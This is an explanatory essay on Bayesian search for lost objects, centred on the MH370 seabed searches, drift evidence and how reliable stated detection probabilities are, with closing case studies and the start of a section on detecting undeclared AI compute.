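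The evidence is thin, because a flight on autopilot produces the same handshakes whether the pilot is unconscious or awake. The practical reason justifies starting near the arc, even for a planner who thinks a glide quite possible, but it doesn't affect how likely the wreck is to be there. Suppose a planner gives a controlled glide a probability of 0.3, and a strip near the arc would be certain to contain the wreck after an uncontrolled crash but would have only a 0.2 probability of containing it after a glide. The probability that the wreck is in the strip is then 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.76. Under the ATSB's assumption it would be 1, and the planner would read far too much into a null result there.

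Davey and colleagues treated the descent less strictly. On the ATSB's advice, they spread each particle's weight evenly over a disk with a radius of 15 nautical miles, then let it decline beyond the edge along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 30 nautical miles. By that formula, only about 40% of the probability lies within 20 nautical miles of the arc, and about 1% lies more than 100 nautical miles from where the aircraft was at 00:19. The map therefore includes moderate glides but gives almost no probability to the longest ones. They also warned that the search zone might have to grow if the descent differed from those they had considered.

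### The recommended zones

Ships and aircraft first searched for floating debris, in areas that investigators moved repeatedly. On March 17, 2014, investigators marked out 600,000 km² about 2,500 km from Perth. Ten days later, they were more confident in radar data indicating that the aircraft had flown faster near Malaysia. It would then have burned more fuel and come down sooner, so they moved the area northeast along the arc.

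In June 2014, the ATSB combined five separate analyses to define three possible zones for the underwater search. In November 2015, Davey and colleagues marked an indicative search area on their map.

| Zone | Area (km²) | Latitude (degrees south) | Assumption about the descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority, 2014 | 60,450 | 27.4 to 32.1 | No pilot |
| Medium, 2014 | 240,000 | 24.4 to 34.7 | A reasonable glide past the arc |
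| Wide, 2014 | 1,120,000 | 16.4 to 39 | The longest glide |
| Indicative, 2015 | 100,000 | Roughly 33 to 39 | Disk with gradual decline |

The 2015 area is about six times the size of the Air France circle. FlightGlobal reported that the 2015 area followed about 700 km of the seventh arc, with the wreck most likely within 20 nautical miles of the arc. It lies entirely south of the 2014 priority zone, even though both were calculated from the same handshakes. Part of the shift is probably because the 2014 analyses relied more on matching the frequencies, which were very sensitive to the baseline.

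The ATSB ranked the possible widths by how likely they were to include the wreck, but did not give a probability for any of its three zones. Davey and colleagues drew the smallest regions that held 90%, 95% and 99% of the probability on their map. However, they gave no probability for the 100,000 km² rectangle, and their percentages hold only if the assumptions about speed, maneuvers and descent are right.

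### What the flaperon changed

On July 29, 2015, 508 days after the crash, a flaperon, a movable panel from the rear edge of a wing, washed up on Réunion, an island near Madagascar. Investigators later confirmed that it came from MH370. Davey and colleagues updated their map by multiplying the probability of each possible crash site by the chance that debris from there would reach Réunion in 508 days. The Air France analysts later wished they had used their own drift evidence this way.

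To estimate the chance of debris reaching Réunion, the analysts used 30 years of tracks from drifting buoys. They chose buoys that had lost their underwater sea anchors, because these probably drift more like a floating panel. Too few had made the whole journey, so the analysts made longer artificial tracks by joining those of buoys that had passed close to the same point, sometimes in different years.

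The update moved the map very slightly north, and the authors called the effect negligible. Debris from many places could have reached Réunion within 508 days, so finding it there did little to show where it had started. The ATSB's *Operational Search for MH370* (2017) reports that later drift studies narrowed the likely area.

The absence of other debris by late 2015 was potentially more informative. Many buoys from the region north of the search area had reached Madagascar or Tanzania within 300 days, so if the aircraft had crashed in that region, people should probably have found pieces much earlier. Buoys from farther south had mostly drifted east toward Australia and New Zealand. But to include the absence of debris in the calculation, the analysts would have needed to estimate how many pieces were afloat and how likely someone on a beach was to recognize one. They could not estimate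 either with any confidence, so they left it out.

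## Why has MH370 not been found?

Between October 2014 and January 2026, searchers scanned about 240,000 km² of the Indian Ocean floor, an area almost as large as the United Kingdom, without finding MH370. The wreck may lie just outside the area they covered, or inside it but missed by sonar. It could also be far from anywhere they have looked, if the analysts relied on a wrong assumption about the flight. When the first large search found nothing, the odds shifted toward the seabed farther north, but a second search covered that area and found nothing either.

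### The searches so far

During the surface search in 2014, ships listened for the aircraft's locator beacons and sent an underwater vehicle to check possible signals near 21 degrees south, but nothing there came from MH370. The sonar searches then followed the seventh arc, the curve of possible positions that analysts had calculated from the last satellite handshake.

| Search | Dates | Area (km²) | Sensors | Stated detection probability |
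|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian-led | October 2014 – January 2017 | 120,000 | Towed sonars, with robotic vehicles for rough ground | Above 0.95 on most ground |
| Ocean Infinity | January – June 2018 | 112,000 | Fleet of robotic vehicles with sonar | – |
| Ocean Infinity | March 2025, then late December 2025 – January 23, 2026 | About 7,570 | Robotic vehicles with sonar | – |
| Ocean Infinity | From December 6, 2026 | 7,428.54 (planned) | Robotic vehicles with sonar | – |

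Ocean Infinity is a marine robotics company that works for Malaysia on a "no find, no fee" basis. In 2018 its ship, carrying up to eight vehicles that needed no tow cable, covered 112,000 km² in under five months. The Australian-led search had taken 27 months to cover slightly more. The company does not seem to have published a detection probability comparable with the ATSB's.

Ocean Infinity's current agreement covers 15,000 km², about half of which it had searched by January 2026. Xinhua's *Malaysia confirms resumption of search for MH370 wreckage* (2026) reports that the company has until June 30, 2027, to finish the rest and will work intermittently for a total of 60 days. It is using the Armada 86 05, a ship that also took part in the search earlier in 2026. Gartland (2026) reports in *Ocean Infinity’s search for MH370 due to resume on December 6* that the ship's vehicles can stay submerged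 for up to four days. As of December 7, Malaysia had not announced a find.

### How well could the sonar see?

The ATSB required sonars that could detect an object of two cubic meters, about the size of one of the aircraft's engines without its cover. Each sonar system first had to find five test targets on the seabed. Based on earlier deep-water crashes, the ATSB expected the wreckage to cover at least 100 by 100 meters, and very likely more than 200 by 200 meters.

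The towed vehicles scanned a strip two kilometers wide and could trail nine kilometers behind the ship. On steep ground the crew had to raise them, which spoiled the images, and ridges cast sonar shadows that could hide wreckage. The first pass left gaps in about 2% of the area. Another 2% was difficult ground, such as rock fields, where an analyst might not recognize debris. The ATSB assigned a detection probability of zero to gaps, 0.5 to 0.9 (usually 0.7) to difficult ground, and more than 0.95 to everything else. It then sent robotic vehicles to scan many of the gaps.

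By November 2016, the ATSB had figures for the highest-priority area, which ran from 36 to 39.3 degrees south and extended about 25 nautical miles to either side of the arc. The last column of the table shows how much each kind of ground adds to the chance of missing the wreck, assuming the wreck is equally likely to be anywhere in this area.

| Ground | Share of area | Detection probability | Added chance of a miss |
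|---|---|---|---|
| Good images | 98.83% | 0.95 | 0.049 |
| Difficult ground | 0.98% | 0.7 | 0.003 |
| Gaps larger than 200 by 200 meters | 0.19% | 0 | 0.002 |
| Total | 100% | | 0.054 |

On these figures, steep terrain accounts for little of the chance that the search missed the aircraft, although it is a popular explanation for the failure. About nine-tenths of that chance comes from ground with good images, where the ATSB's rating still allows up to a 5% probability of a miss. If the detection probability there was 0.99, the total chance of a miss falls to 0.015, and gaps and difficult ground account for a third of it.

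If the searchers missed the wreckage where the images were good, they most likely misinterpreted what they saw. Analysts marked 661 unusual features and rated two as high interest, 41 as possibly related to the aircraft and 618 as unlikely to be. Closer inspection of the 82 most promising features found four shipwrecks, but most of the 618 were never inspected more closely. Several teams reviewed the data independently, which protects against a mistake by one tired analyst. It offers less protection if the wreckage looks like scattered rocks, because every team looked at the same images. The Scorpion searchers had a similar problem with their piece of bent metal.

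A fault in the tow cables also left long strips, 100 to 150 meters wide, without data from the echo sounder that scanned the seabed directly beneath the vehicle. The contractor towed a vehicle over a known shipwreck and found that the side-scan sonar alone could detect low-lying debris 200 meters across, at least on fairly flat ground. The ATSB then stopped counting many of these strips as gaps. That seems reasonable, since most debris fields would have extended past both sides of a strip.

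### The null result moves the map north

According to the map that Davey and colleagues drew in November 2015, the aircraft was ten times more likely to have crossed the arc near 38 degrees south than near 36. The searchers therefore concentrated on the south, where they covered up to about 40 nautical miles on either side of the arc. Between 32.8 and 36 degrees, they had searched only 10 to 21 nautical miles out from the arc.

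In November 2016, with the search almost complete, the ATSB brought together experts on satellite data, aircraft performance, sonar and ocean drift to re-examine the evidence. When they removed the searched areas from the map, the remaining probability lay in two places, one to the north and one to the south. The debris made the southern one unlikely. That left about 25,000 km² between roughly 32.5 and 36 degrees south, mostly just beyond the edges of the narrower strip.

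Finding nothing also changed the probabilities of the different autopilot settings. Davey and colleagues first treated five settings as equally likely. The satellite data then made two of them more likely: following a programmed route and holding a constant track relative to true north. Both tend to lead to the southern end of the search area, so the failure to find anything there made them less likely, and it made the other three, which lead farther north, more likely. Experienced Boeing 777 pilots told the meeting that crews usually fly a programmed route or hold a constant magnetic heading. Constant magnetic heading is one of the three northern settings, so their advice further raised the probability that the aircraft was farther north. But the pilots were describing ordinary flights, and nobody knows why MH370 went where it did.

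The experts also narrowed the search to 25 nautical miles on either side of the arc. A section of wing flap had washed up near Tanzania in June 2016, and the ATSB's examination indicated that it was probably retracted when it broke off. A pilot following the standard ditching procedure would have extended the flaps. A new analysis of the last two satellite messages also suggested a dive, with the aircraft descending at 2,900 to 15,200 feet per minute at the first message and 13,800 to 25,300 feet per minute eight seconds later. In simulations with similar dives, the aircraft came down within 15 nautical miles of the arc.

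On this evidence, the experts put 99% of the probability within 25 nautical miles of the arc. The 2015 map put about 40% within 20 nautical miles of it. The estimates differ partly because the experts used the log-on frequencies that Davey and colleagues had discarded. The calculated descent rates assume that the terminal was still receiving valid speed and direction data. Even if the rates are right, the aircraft was still in the air when it sent its last message, so a pilot could in principle have pulled out of the dive and glided on.

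*The Strategist*, an Australian policy publication, reported that mathematicians put the chance of finding the wreck in the new area at 85% or more, and that searching it would cost about $50 million. The three governments in charge had already agreed to stop at 120,000 km² unless new evidence pointed to a specific location. Australia's transport minister did not think the new area, at 25,000 km², was specific enough (Creedy, 2016, *New MH370 search area not specific enough, says Minister*). The search ended on January 17, 2017.

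### What the debris added

By the time of the 2016 review, people had found about 20 pieces of debris that probably or certainly came from MH370, all in the western Indian Ocean. The ATSB asked CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, to work out where the debris had started drifting. Earlier drift studies had assumed that the wind pushed debris at between 0 and 5% of the wind's speed, which left a wide range of possible crash sites. To narrow this range, Griffin, Oke and Jones (2016, *The search for MH370 and ocean surface drift*) built life-size copies of three recovered parts, including the flaperon that had reached Réunion, and set them adrift next to oceanographic buoys, whose drift across the Indian Ocean was already well known.

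They then simulated the drift of debris from starting points all along the arc and compared the results with what people had found and not found.

| Observation | Starting latitudes it counts against (degrees south) |
|---|---|
| Aircraft and ships saw no debris in March and April 2014 | North of 32, and mildly 32 to 34 |
| Nobody found debris in Africa before December 2015 | North of 32 or 33 |
| The flaperon reached Réunion by July 2015 | South of 36 |
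| Nobody found debris in Australia | 33 to 35, 36 to 37, and 39 to 42 |

Only latitudes around 35 to 36 degrees south fit all four observations, because of the currents in March 2014. Satellite measurements of sea level showed a current about 150 km wide flowing west near 35 degrees south, while the water on either side flowed east. The westward current would have carried debris about 500 km away from Australia before turning north, and the search aircraft never went there.

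Three of the four observations are null results, which Davey and colleagues had left out of their map because they had no detection probability for them. Griffin and colleagues did not have a precise figure either, but they had some evidence that people had looked. In the 13 months after the crash, volunteers carried out 387 clean-ups on the coast of Western Australia and removed more than 17 tonnes of rubbish. The ATSB checked the suspicious items and did not confirm that any came from the aircraft.

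In early simulations, flaperons from 35 degrees south were most likely to pass Réunion about four months too late. *Important Questions About “Most Likely” MH370 Crash Site*, a blog article skeptical of CSIRO's site, raised this mismatch. In 2017 the CSIRO team cut a real Boeing 777 flaperon down to match the damaged one and put it in the sea. Its lopsided shape made it drift at an angle to the wind, which explained the July arrival better. This removed an objection, but one object's arrival is still weak evidence for an exact latitude, since ocean eddies can speed up or delay a single piece by months.

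Satellite images seemed to make the location more precise. Four French images from March 23, 2014, showed at least 70 objects floating west of the arc, and Geoscience Australia, the national mapping agency, rated 12 of them as probably man-made. CSIRO calculated that if they came from MH370, the aircraft most likely crashed at 35.6 degrees south, 92.8 degrees east. The ATSB called the agreement with the other evidence "compelling", but conceded that the images could not establish what the objects were. In July 2017 David Griffin, who led the drift work, told a conference, "We think we know quite precisely where the plane is", according to The New Daily's *CSIRO scientists ‘know precisely where MH370 is’ after modelling the ocean* (2017).

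In 2018, Ocean Infinity searched this area first, found nothing, and continued north along the arc to about 25 degrees south. The objects in the images may have been rubbish, like the first floating objects searchers saw after Air France 447 was lost.

### How much did the surface search rule out?

If the wreck is not near 35 degrees south, the evidence against sites farther north becomes important, and much of that evidence comes from the failed surface search. Griffin and Oke (2017), in Part IV of *The search for MH370 and ocean surface drift*, tested it with a hypothetical crash at 30.5 degrees south. Between March 28 and April 1, 2014, eight to eleven aircraft a day flew over the area where the debris would have drifted, on tracks 12 to 16 nautical miles apart.

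Suppose that 200 pieces were afloat and that half were inside the day's search area. If crews could see a tenth of the ground between tracks, they would spot

200 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 10 pieces a day,

or 50 in five days. Halving both the number of pieces and the width of the visible strip still leaves about 12. Griffin and Oke concluded that the crews would have had to be very unlucky to see nothing.

If the crews should have seen 12 pieces on average and each sighting was independent, the chance of seeing none was about 6 in a million. But the width of the visible strip is unknown, and if the estimate is wrong, the same error affects every flight. Nobody had measured how far away a radar could detect a flaperon, and Griffin and Oke recommended doing so. If the strip was a tenth as wide as their more cautious figure, the expected number of sightings would fall to about 1.2 and the chance of seeing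 none would rise to about 0.3.

The Air France case suggests taking that possibility seriously, since Stone and colleagues allowed a 0.7 chance that the surface search there had been ineffective. If the chance of such a failure for MH370 was even 0.2, the surface search can reduce the odds of a northern site by at most a factor of five. A northern crash remains unlikely, partly because no debris turned up in Africa before December 2015, but the surface search alone does not rule it out.

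### Dividing belief among the explanations

Suppose that analysts give a search zone a 0.9 probability of containing the wreck, and that a search would detect a wreck there with probability 0.95. The chance that the wreck is in the zone and the search misses it is 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045, and the chance that it is outside the zone is 0.1. If the search finds nothing, dividing each figure by their total of 0.145 gives the new probabilities. The probability that the wreck is outside the zone rises from 0.1 to 0.69, and the probability that it is in the zone but was missed is 0.31.

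The 0.1 probability that the wreck is outside the zone can be split into 0.04 for a wreck just beyond it, on a map whose assumptions are sound, and 0.06 for a wreck elsewhere because an assumption was wrong. For example, the aircraft may have turned late in the flight, or a pilot may have glided it far from the arc. After the first null result, the searchers cover the neighboring area, also with a detection probability of 0.95, and again find nothing.

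| Where the wreck is | Before searching | After the zone | After the zone and neighboring ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the zone | 0.90 | 0.31 | 0.42 |
| Just beyond it | 0.04 | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Elsewhere, because an assumption was wrong | 0.06 | 0.41 | 0.56 |

The first null result multiplies the probability that the wreck is in the neighboring ground and the probability that an assumption is wrong by the same factor, so their ratio stays at two to three. Only other evidence, such as debris or a search of the neighboring ground, can change that ratio. The second null result nearly rules out the neighboring ground. It makes a wrong assumption more likely, but it also makes it more likely that the searchers missed the wreck the first time.

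The real searches went much the same way, with the 25,000 km² area as the neighboring ground. If that area had an 85% chance of containing the wreck, and Ocean Infinity's sonar was as good as the ATSB's, finding nothing there in 2018 reduced that chance to 22%.

By then, the two large searches had covered most of a strip reaching 20 to 25 nautical miles either side of the arc, from about 25 to 39 degrees south. Whether the wreck is more likely to be inside or outside this strip depends on how much one trusts the assumptions of 2016. If the strip held 0.99 of the probability, and the searchers covered all of it with a detection probability of 0.95, there is now a 0.83 chance that the wreck lies inside it and was missed. If the strip held only 0.9, the chance that the wreck lies outside is 0.69, as in the first example. Someone who accepts 0.99 should therefore search the strip again, and someone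 who accepts 0.9 should look farther out.

The lower figure seems more realistic, because the 0.99 comes from a model in which the aircraft dived and nobody pulled it out of the dive, and it leaves out most of the doubt about the model itself. A higher detection probability would strengthen the case for searching outside the strip. If the detection probability were 0.99 instead of 0.95, and the strip held 0.9 of the probability before the search, the chance that the wreck is outside would rise to 0.92.

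### Rival locations

Several independent researchers have proposed sites for the wreck. In 2020 a group that included Bobby Ulich, Victor Iannello and Richard Godfrey combined the satellite data with fuel calculations and drift evidence to estimate a location near 34.2 degrees south. Charitha Pattiaratchi, an oceanographer at the University of Western Australia, used drift modeling to argue for a site near 32.5 degrees south. Both sites are close to the arc, in or near areas that have already been searched. If the wreck is at either one, the sonar probably missed it.

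Others think a pilot was in control of the aircraft until the end, in which case it could have crashed much farther from the arc. Vincent Lyne, a researcher in Tasmania, argues for a deliberate ditching near a deep hole at the eastern end of Broken Ridge, an underwater plateau. Supporters of such theories often point to data from the captain's home flight simulator. Weeks before the flight, someone had used it to simulate a route up the Strait of Malacca and then south until the fuel ran out. The ATSB considered what this would mean for the search area. But the simulated aircraft flew farther than MH370's fuel allowed, and its route did not match the satellite data. The retracted flap and the steep descent are also evidence against a controlled ditching, though weaker evidence against a glide that ended in a crash.

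Drift evidence counts against sites beyond the southern end of the search area. In AirlineRatings' *MH370 unlikely to be north or south of existing search area*, Griffin points out that drifting buoys from that part of the ocean reach Australia, where nobody has found debris. He concedes that the available drift models and buoy tracks are not ideal for this purpose.

The most disputed method uses amateur radio. Operators around the world exchange weak signals through a system called WSPR and record their strength and frequency in a public database. Godfrey, a British engineer, argues that an aircraft crossing the path between two stations disturbs the signal, and that he can therefore trace MH370's route from unusual records that night. He proposes a site near 29 degrees south. Joe Taylor, the Nobel Prize-winning physicist who devised the system, does not believe its old records can be used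 to track aircraft.

The skeptics have the better case. An aircraft thousands of kilometers from both stations scatters very little of the signal toward the receiver, and the upper atmosphere constantly causes much larger changes in the signal. Because many signal paths cross the ocean, an analyst can find unusual records near almost any proposed route. If such records are about as common along false routes as along the true one, finding them should hardly change the map. Godfrey would need to show that the method can distinguish true routes from false ones on flights whose routes he did not know in advance.

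### Why search the same ground twice?

The Australian-led searchers had already covered 48% of the difficult areas at least twice before 2017. One of these areas was the Geelvinck Fracture Zone, a very large, steep ridge that crosses the whole width of the search area in a high-probability part of the map. The ATSB searched it with both towed and robotic vehicles along lines in different directions, so that ground in shadow on one pass might be visible on another.

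Returning to gaps and difficult ground is efficient. After a search finds nothing, and before rescaling, a gap keeps all of its prior probability, difficult ground keeps about 30%, and ground with good images keeps 5% or less. A square kilometer of gap is therefore at least 20 times as likely to contain the wreck as a well-searched one next to it. But the gaps are small, and in the area that the ATSB rated in 2016 they accounted for only about 4% of the probability that searchers had missed a wreck there.

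A second search of the well-covered ground is harder to justify, but it can still make sense. In the last column of the table, the probability that the wreck lies in the searched zone is 0.42, and the probability that an assumption is wrong is 0.56. Suppose that the 0.42 is spread evenly over 120,000 km², and the 0.56 over the roughly 900,000 km² still unsearched in the ATSB's widest 2014 zone. Each square kilometer of the old zone is then more than five times as likely to contain the wreck as one of new ground. A second pass would be the better use of a ship if it had more than about a 0.17 chance of finding a wreck that the first had missed.

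The second pass's chance might be even lower than that if it repeats the first, because a rock field that hid the debris from one side-scan sonar will probably hide it from another on the same course. Searching from a different direction or with a higher-resolution instrument gives a better chance. The ATSB found that synthetic aperture sonar, which combines successive echoes into a more detailed image, left far fewer areas of complex terrain where detection was doubtful.

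It is not clear how much of the current search area has been searched before. Malaysia's transport ministry says that it chose the area with the highest probability of containing the aircraft, but Edwards (2026) notes in *Malaysia sets out timeline as MH370 search resumes* that the announcement gave no coordinates. Even the highest probability on the map could be quite low by now, because so much of the likely area has already been searched.

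## How often do lost objects turn up where searchers had already looked?

After a failed search, such as those for MH370, nobody can say whether the searchers passed over the object until someone finds it. Evidence on how often searchers miss things therefore comes from objects that turned up later and from experiments in which researchers hide the objects. In one set of trials on land, searchers' estimates of the share of objects they had found were wrong by about 25 percentage points on average.

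The reputation of Bayesian search rests on a handful of famous successes. Keller's 2015 slides list the Scorpion, the steamship Central America and Air France 447. Stone's 2017 slides also count the aircraft of the aviator Steve Fossett, which disappeared in 2007, as a successful application. Metron analyzed that search, and *Applying optimal search theory to inland SAR* (Keller, 2010) describes how Keller built a map from several scenarios and updated it to account for the flights that had found nothing. But a hiker led searchers to the wreck. Lists like these leave out the failures, so they can't give a success rate.

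A fairer test scores maps against past searches that weren't chosen for their success. *Determining Probabilistic Spatial Patterns of Lost Persons and their Detection Characteristics* (Koester, 2018) describes such a test for people lost on land. A random map scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. Maps based only on how far earlier lost people had traveled scored 0.78. If the scale is linear, the average person was in the most probable 11% of the map's area. The score may be too high, because the maps and the test cases came from the same database. The test also doesn't account for detection, since a searcher in the right place can still fail to see the person.

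### Three wrecks

The Central America sank in a hurricane in 1857, in water almost 8,000 feet deep, with a cargo of gold. Treasure hunters commissioned a probability map in 1985, and Stone's *Search for the SS Central America* (1992) says the search plan that found the wreck was based on it. In a memoir excerpted by the Numismatic Bibliomania Society, a member of the team recalls that the sonar survey showed what looked like a sidewheel steamship inside the area of highest probability. Only three such ships had sunk in deep water off that coast, so it was a natural favorite, but it turned out to be a different ship. Outside's *Billion Dollar Boat* reports that in September 1988, after two seasons and nearly six months at sea, the team's leader was far from sure he was any closer to the gold.

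They found the wreck that month, apparently at another spot that the sonar had already imaged. If so, the sonar had recorded the wreck, but nobody had recognized it. A planner who assumed the rest of the surveyed area was empty after ruling out the favorite site would have sent the ship away from the wreck.

The Argentine submarine San Juan disappeared in November 2017 with 44 people on board. Hydrophones used to detect nuclear tests had picked up a sound like an explosion, and the navy concentrated its search around the estimated source. A year later Ocean Infinity found the wreck inside the general search area, about 900 meters down in rough terrain. This is not clearly a miss, because a ship can cover an area on the chart without its sonar having a clear view into a ravine, and it is uncertain whether any earlier sonar had a clear view of this site.

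Fossett's case is clearer. He took off from a Nevada ranch on September 3, 2007, in a two-seat, partly fabric-covered aircraft and never returned. The Civil Air Patrol, a volunteer auxiliary of the US Air Force, led the search. According to Smithsonian magazine's *The Search for Steve Fossett*, search teams covered 30,000 square nautical miles, and pilots flew some strips two or three times to reach what they called a 99% probability of detection. About a year later, a hiker found Fossett's pilot certificate in California's Sierra Nevada. Searchers then found the wreckage half a mile away, according to the FAA's *The Steve Fossett Accident*.

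In The Record-Courier's *Area where Fossett found difficult to search by air* (2008), Ronald Butts, a Civil Air Patrol officer, counts 32 sorties and 65 hours of flying over the crash area in the first two weeks. He put the chance of spotting the debris from the air at less than 10%, because of the trees, the steep ground and the probable fire. The 99% figure may have referred to easier terrain. Still, a planner who applied it to the crash area would have divided the odds of the wreck being there by 100, whereas using 10% would have cut them by only a tenth.

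Butts did not specify whether his figure was for one flight or for all of them. If each of the 32 sorties had an independent 10% chance of finding the wreck, together they had a 97% chance. Since none did, either the chance per flight was far below 10%, or the same trees and burned fabric hid the wreck from every crew. Smithsonian's reporter saw how hard wrecks are to spot when his crew flew to an old one whose coordinates they already had. The aircraft was larger than Fossett's, and four people were looking at a patch of ground less than 900 feet below, but nobody saw the wreck until the fifth pass.

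Accounts differ on how seriously the searchers took the area. Butts said they had covered it well because a radar track led there, while the Gilroy Dispatch reported that the California Civil Air Patrol had flown over it 19 times without considering it a likely place for the wreck. If the track was Fossett's, it deserved attention, because half of the missing aircraft with radar data in a study that Koester summarizes lay within 0.8 nautical miles of their last radar position. Yet by the summer of 2008, according to National Geographic's *Steve Fossett’s Wreck Location Suggests Overlooked Clue*, searchers were concentrating on an area about 50 miles from the wreck.

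The Scorpion searchers had also photographed debris near the hull months before they found it, and the tugs had towed hydrophones past Air France 447 twice. Such misses are therefore common in famous searches. They don't establish a general rate, because searches often become famous by taking a long time, and few people write about objects found on the first pass.

### Dummies in the woods

Researchers can avoid this bias by planting the objects. Koester, Cooper and colleagues did this at five American sites in a study for the Coast Guard, *Sweep Width Estimation for Ground Search and Rescue* (2004). They made adult-sized dummies, some white with an orange vest, some blue and some green. At two sites they also put out a hat or a glove, as a clue that a lost person might leave. They placed the objects at random positions along a marked course. More than 100 searchers, with an average of almost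 nine years' experience, walked the courses while an observer recorded what each one saw. In total, the searchers had about 3,800 chances to detect an object.

The researchers calculated the sweep width as twice the distance from the track at which the number of objects missed closer in equaled the number spotted farther out. Dividing the sweep width by the spacing between searchers gives the coverage, and Koopman's exponential formula gives a detection probability of 1 − exp(−coverage). The last column of the table applies this formula to a line of searchers 30 meters apart.

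| Object and place | Sweep width (meters) | Detection probability at 30-meter spacing |
|---|---|---|
| White and orange dummy, Virginia forest in winter | 142 | 0.99 |
| White and orange dummy, California in summer | 82 | 0.93 |
| White and orange dummy, dense Washington forest | 36 | 0.70 |
| Green dummy, dense Washington forest | 17 | 0.43 |
| Orange glove, dense Washington forest | 8 | 0.23 |

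The same search effort can be nearly conclusive or nearly worthless, depending on the vegetation and the object. Land rescue textbooks once gave a single formula for all conditions, based only on the spacing between searchers. According to Koester, the formula came from a 1974 experiment in which searchers about 30 meters apart found 51% of "unconscious" subjects by day and 19% at night.

Detection rates varied even more between individual searchers than between forests. Koester reports that trained searchers found anywhere from 5% to 90% of the same type of object on the same course. More experienced searchers did no better. Some of the misses came from habit. Many dummies were visible only to someone who looked back, which many searchers never did, and a second team with the same habit will miss the same dummies.

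The measured sweep widths are uncertain too. In California, Koester and colleagues' estimate for the white and orange dummy was 70 meters after 105 detection opportunities and 82 after 255, although they thought about 100 were enough for a stable value. According to Koester, by 2018 nobody had repeated an experiment to see whether it gave the same result. The searchers also knew there were dummies to find and spent only a few hours on the course. They would probably do worse on a real search after days without a clue.

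### How well did the searchers judge themselves?

After the course, the searchers estimated what percentage of each type of dummy they had found. Koester and colleagues compared these estimates with the results for the white and orange dummies and the blue ones.

| Searcher's estimate | Share of estimates |
|---|---|
| Too high by more than 10 percentage points | 48% |
| Within 10 points of the result | 22% |
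| Too low by more than 10 points | 30% |

Searchers' estimates were off by an average of 23 points for the white and orange dummies and 25 for the blue ones. Experience made no meaningful difference. Searchers who gave higher estimates tended to find slightly less, which Koester and colleagues attributed to chance. They concluded that an estimate might be no better than a number chosen at random.

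Overconfidence was therefore more common than underconfidence, but not by enough to justify a simple correction. Some planners halve any estimate from an inexperienced team, which would increase the error for the 30% who had already guessed too low.

An error of this size does more harm when searchers repeat a search. Suppose a team reports a detection probability of 0.75, and the true figure is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1. The average is still 0.75, so the planner's update after one failed pass is correct. But a planner who treats three passes as independent puts the chance that they all miss an object in the area at 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25, or about 0.016. The correct figure is half of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 0.063. It is four times as high because each failure is evidence that the team's detection probability was the lower one.

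Planners can get a better estimate by measuring visibility in the search terrain than by asking tired searchers for their impressions, though the result is still approximate. In *Use of the visual range of detection to estimate effective sweep width*, Koester, Chiacchia and colleagues drew on ten experiments to develop a simple method. A team measures how far away it can see a comparable object in the local vegetation, then estimates the effective sweep width by multiplying that distance by 1.8 for a highly visible object, 1.6 for a moderately visible one or 1.1 for one that blends in.

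### How the Coast Guard calculates detection

At sea, planners stopped relying on searchers' estimates long ago. *Search and Rescue Optimal Planning System*, by Kratzke, Stone and Frost, describes SAROPS, the program the US Coast Guard has used since 2007. For each kind of search craft, object and sea condition, SAROPS has a lateral range curve, which gives the probability of detection for each distance at which the craft might pass the object on a long straight leg. For every particle, the program finds the closest approach on each leg of the search and looks up the probability of detection. It then multiplies together the chances of a miss on each leg, as the Air France analysts did for the surface search, and uses the result to update the particle's weight.

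Each particle also has an object type, such as a life raft or a person in the water. A raft is much easier to see, so a search that finds nothing lowers the weight of the raft particles more than the others. This raises the probability that the person never reached a raft.

However, SAROPS treats the legs as independent. If the chance of detection, λ, is 0.3 on each of five legs, SAROPS would calculate a 0.83 chance that the search succeeds. But suppose 0.3 is an average, and there is a 0.5 chance that the object is invisible on every leg (because of its color, say) and a 0.5 chance that it can be detected with probability 0.6 on each leg. The true chance of success is then only 0.49. The separate object types account for part of this problem, but not for causes the planner hasn't listed.

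The Coast Guard's figures are based on experiments. Robe, who headed its search and rescue research from 1984 to 1996, ran more than a dozen detection experiments and was responsible for putting experiment-based sweep widths into the national manual. The program's record in real searches is harder to judge. Stone and colleagues wrote that the Coast Guard had used it successfully but gave no figures, and Kratzke and colleagues describe the method without comparing its predictions with outcomes. Analysts could group searches by the program's predicted chance of success and check, for example, whether those given 0.8 succeeded about 80% of the time. This would test the map and the detection curves together; testing them separately would require cases in which someone later established where the object had been during the search.

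### Where the evidence is only anecdotal

The dummy trials measured the errors of people searching on foot. For searches by aircraft over mountains, by hydrophone or by deep-water sonar, the evidence that stated figures were wrong comes mostly from individual cases like Fossett's. These cases nearly always point to overconfidence, partly because an overly high rating becomes obvious when someone later finds a wreck the searchers missed, but nobody has a reason to check an overly low rating when the search succeeds.

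Experts once had fairly modest expectations of deep-sea search. Walton (1992), in *Evolution of a Search System*, quotes a 1970s US Navy study group that drew on the searches for the Scorpion and the Palomares bomb. The group estimated that the equipment of the time had an 80% chance of finding an object two and a half feet across on 50 square nautical miles of flat seabed in 200 days. Sonar has improved greatly since then, and an airliner's debris field is a much larger target, so the ATSB's figure of more than 0.95 for good ground in the MH370 search is plausible, though small trials can't confirm it.

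Each of the ATSB's sonar systems had to find five test targets. A system with a detection probability of only 0.55 would find all five about 5% of the time, so by the usual statistical standard a perfect score rules out only probabilities below 0.55. Ruling out probabilities below 0.95 would require a system to find 59 targets in a row. The operators would also have to be unaware of the targets' locations, and the targets would have to resemble wreckage on the kind of ground where it might be hidden.

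Without such trials, planners have to allow for the doubt, as Metron did when it capped its sensor figures at 0.9. They can also include the doubt in the calculation. If a planner accepts a detection probability of 0.95 but allows a one in five chance that the true figure is 0.5, the probability of missing an object in the searched area is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.14, almost three times the 0.05 implied by the original figure.

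## What would a search for undeclared AI compute look for, and how well would it see?

No international agreement limits AI training yet, so nobody has searched for compute that breaks one, and there is no record of finds and misses as there is for wrecks and lost hikers. The closest thing to a measured detection probability comes from a test with satellite images, in which a program recognized every data center that drew more than 10 megawatts (MW) and missed all four smaller ones. The published figures for sites that someone has tried to hide are based on expert judgment.

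### Why look beyond the declared sites?

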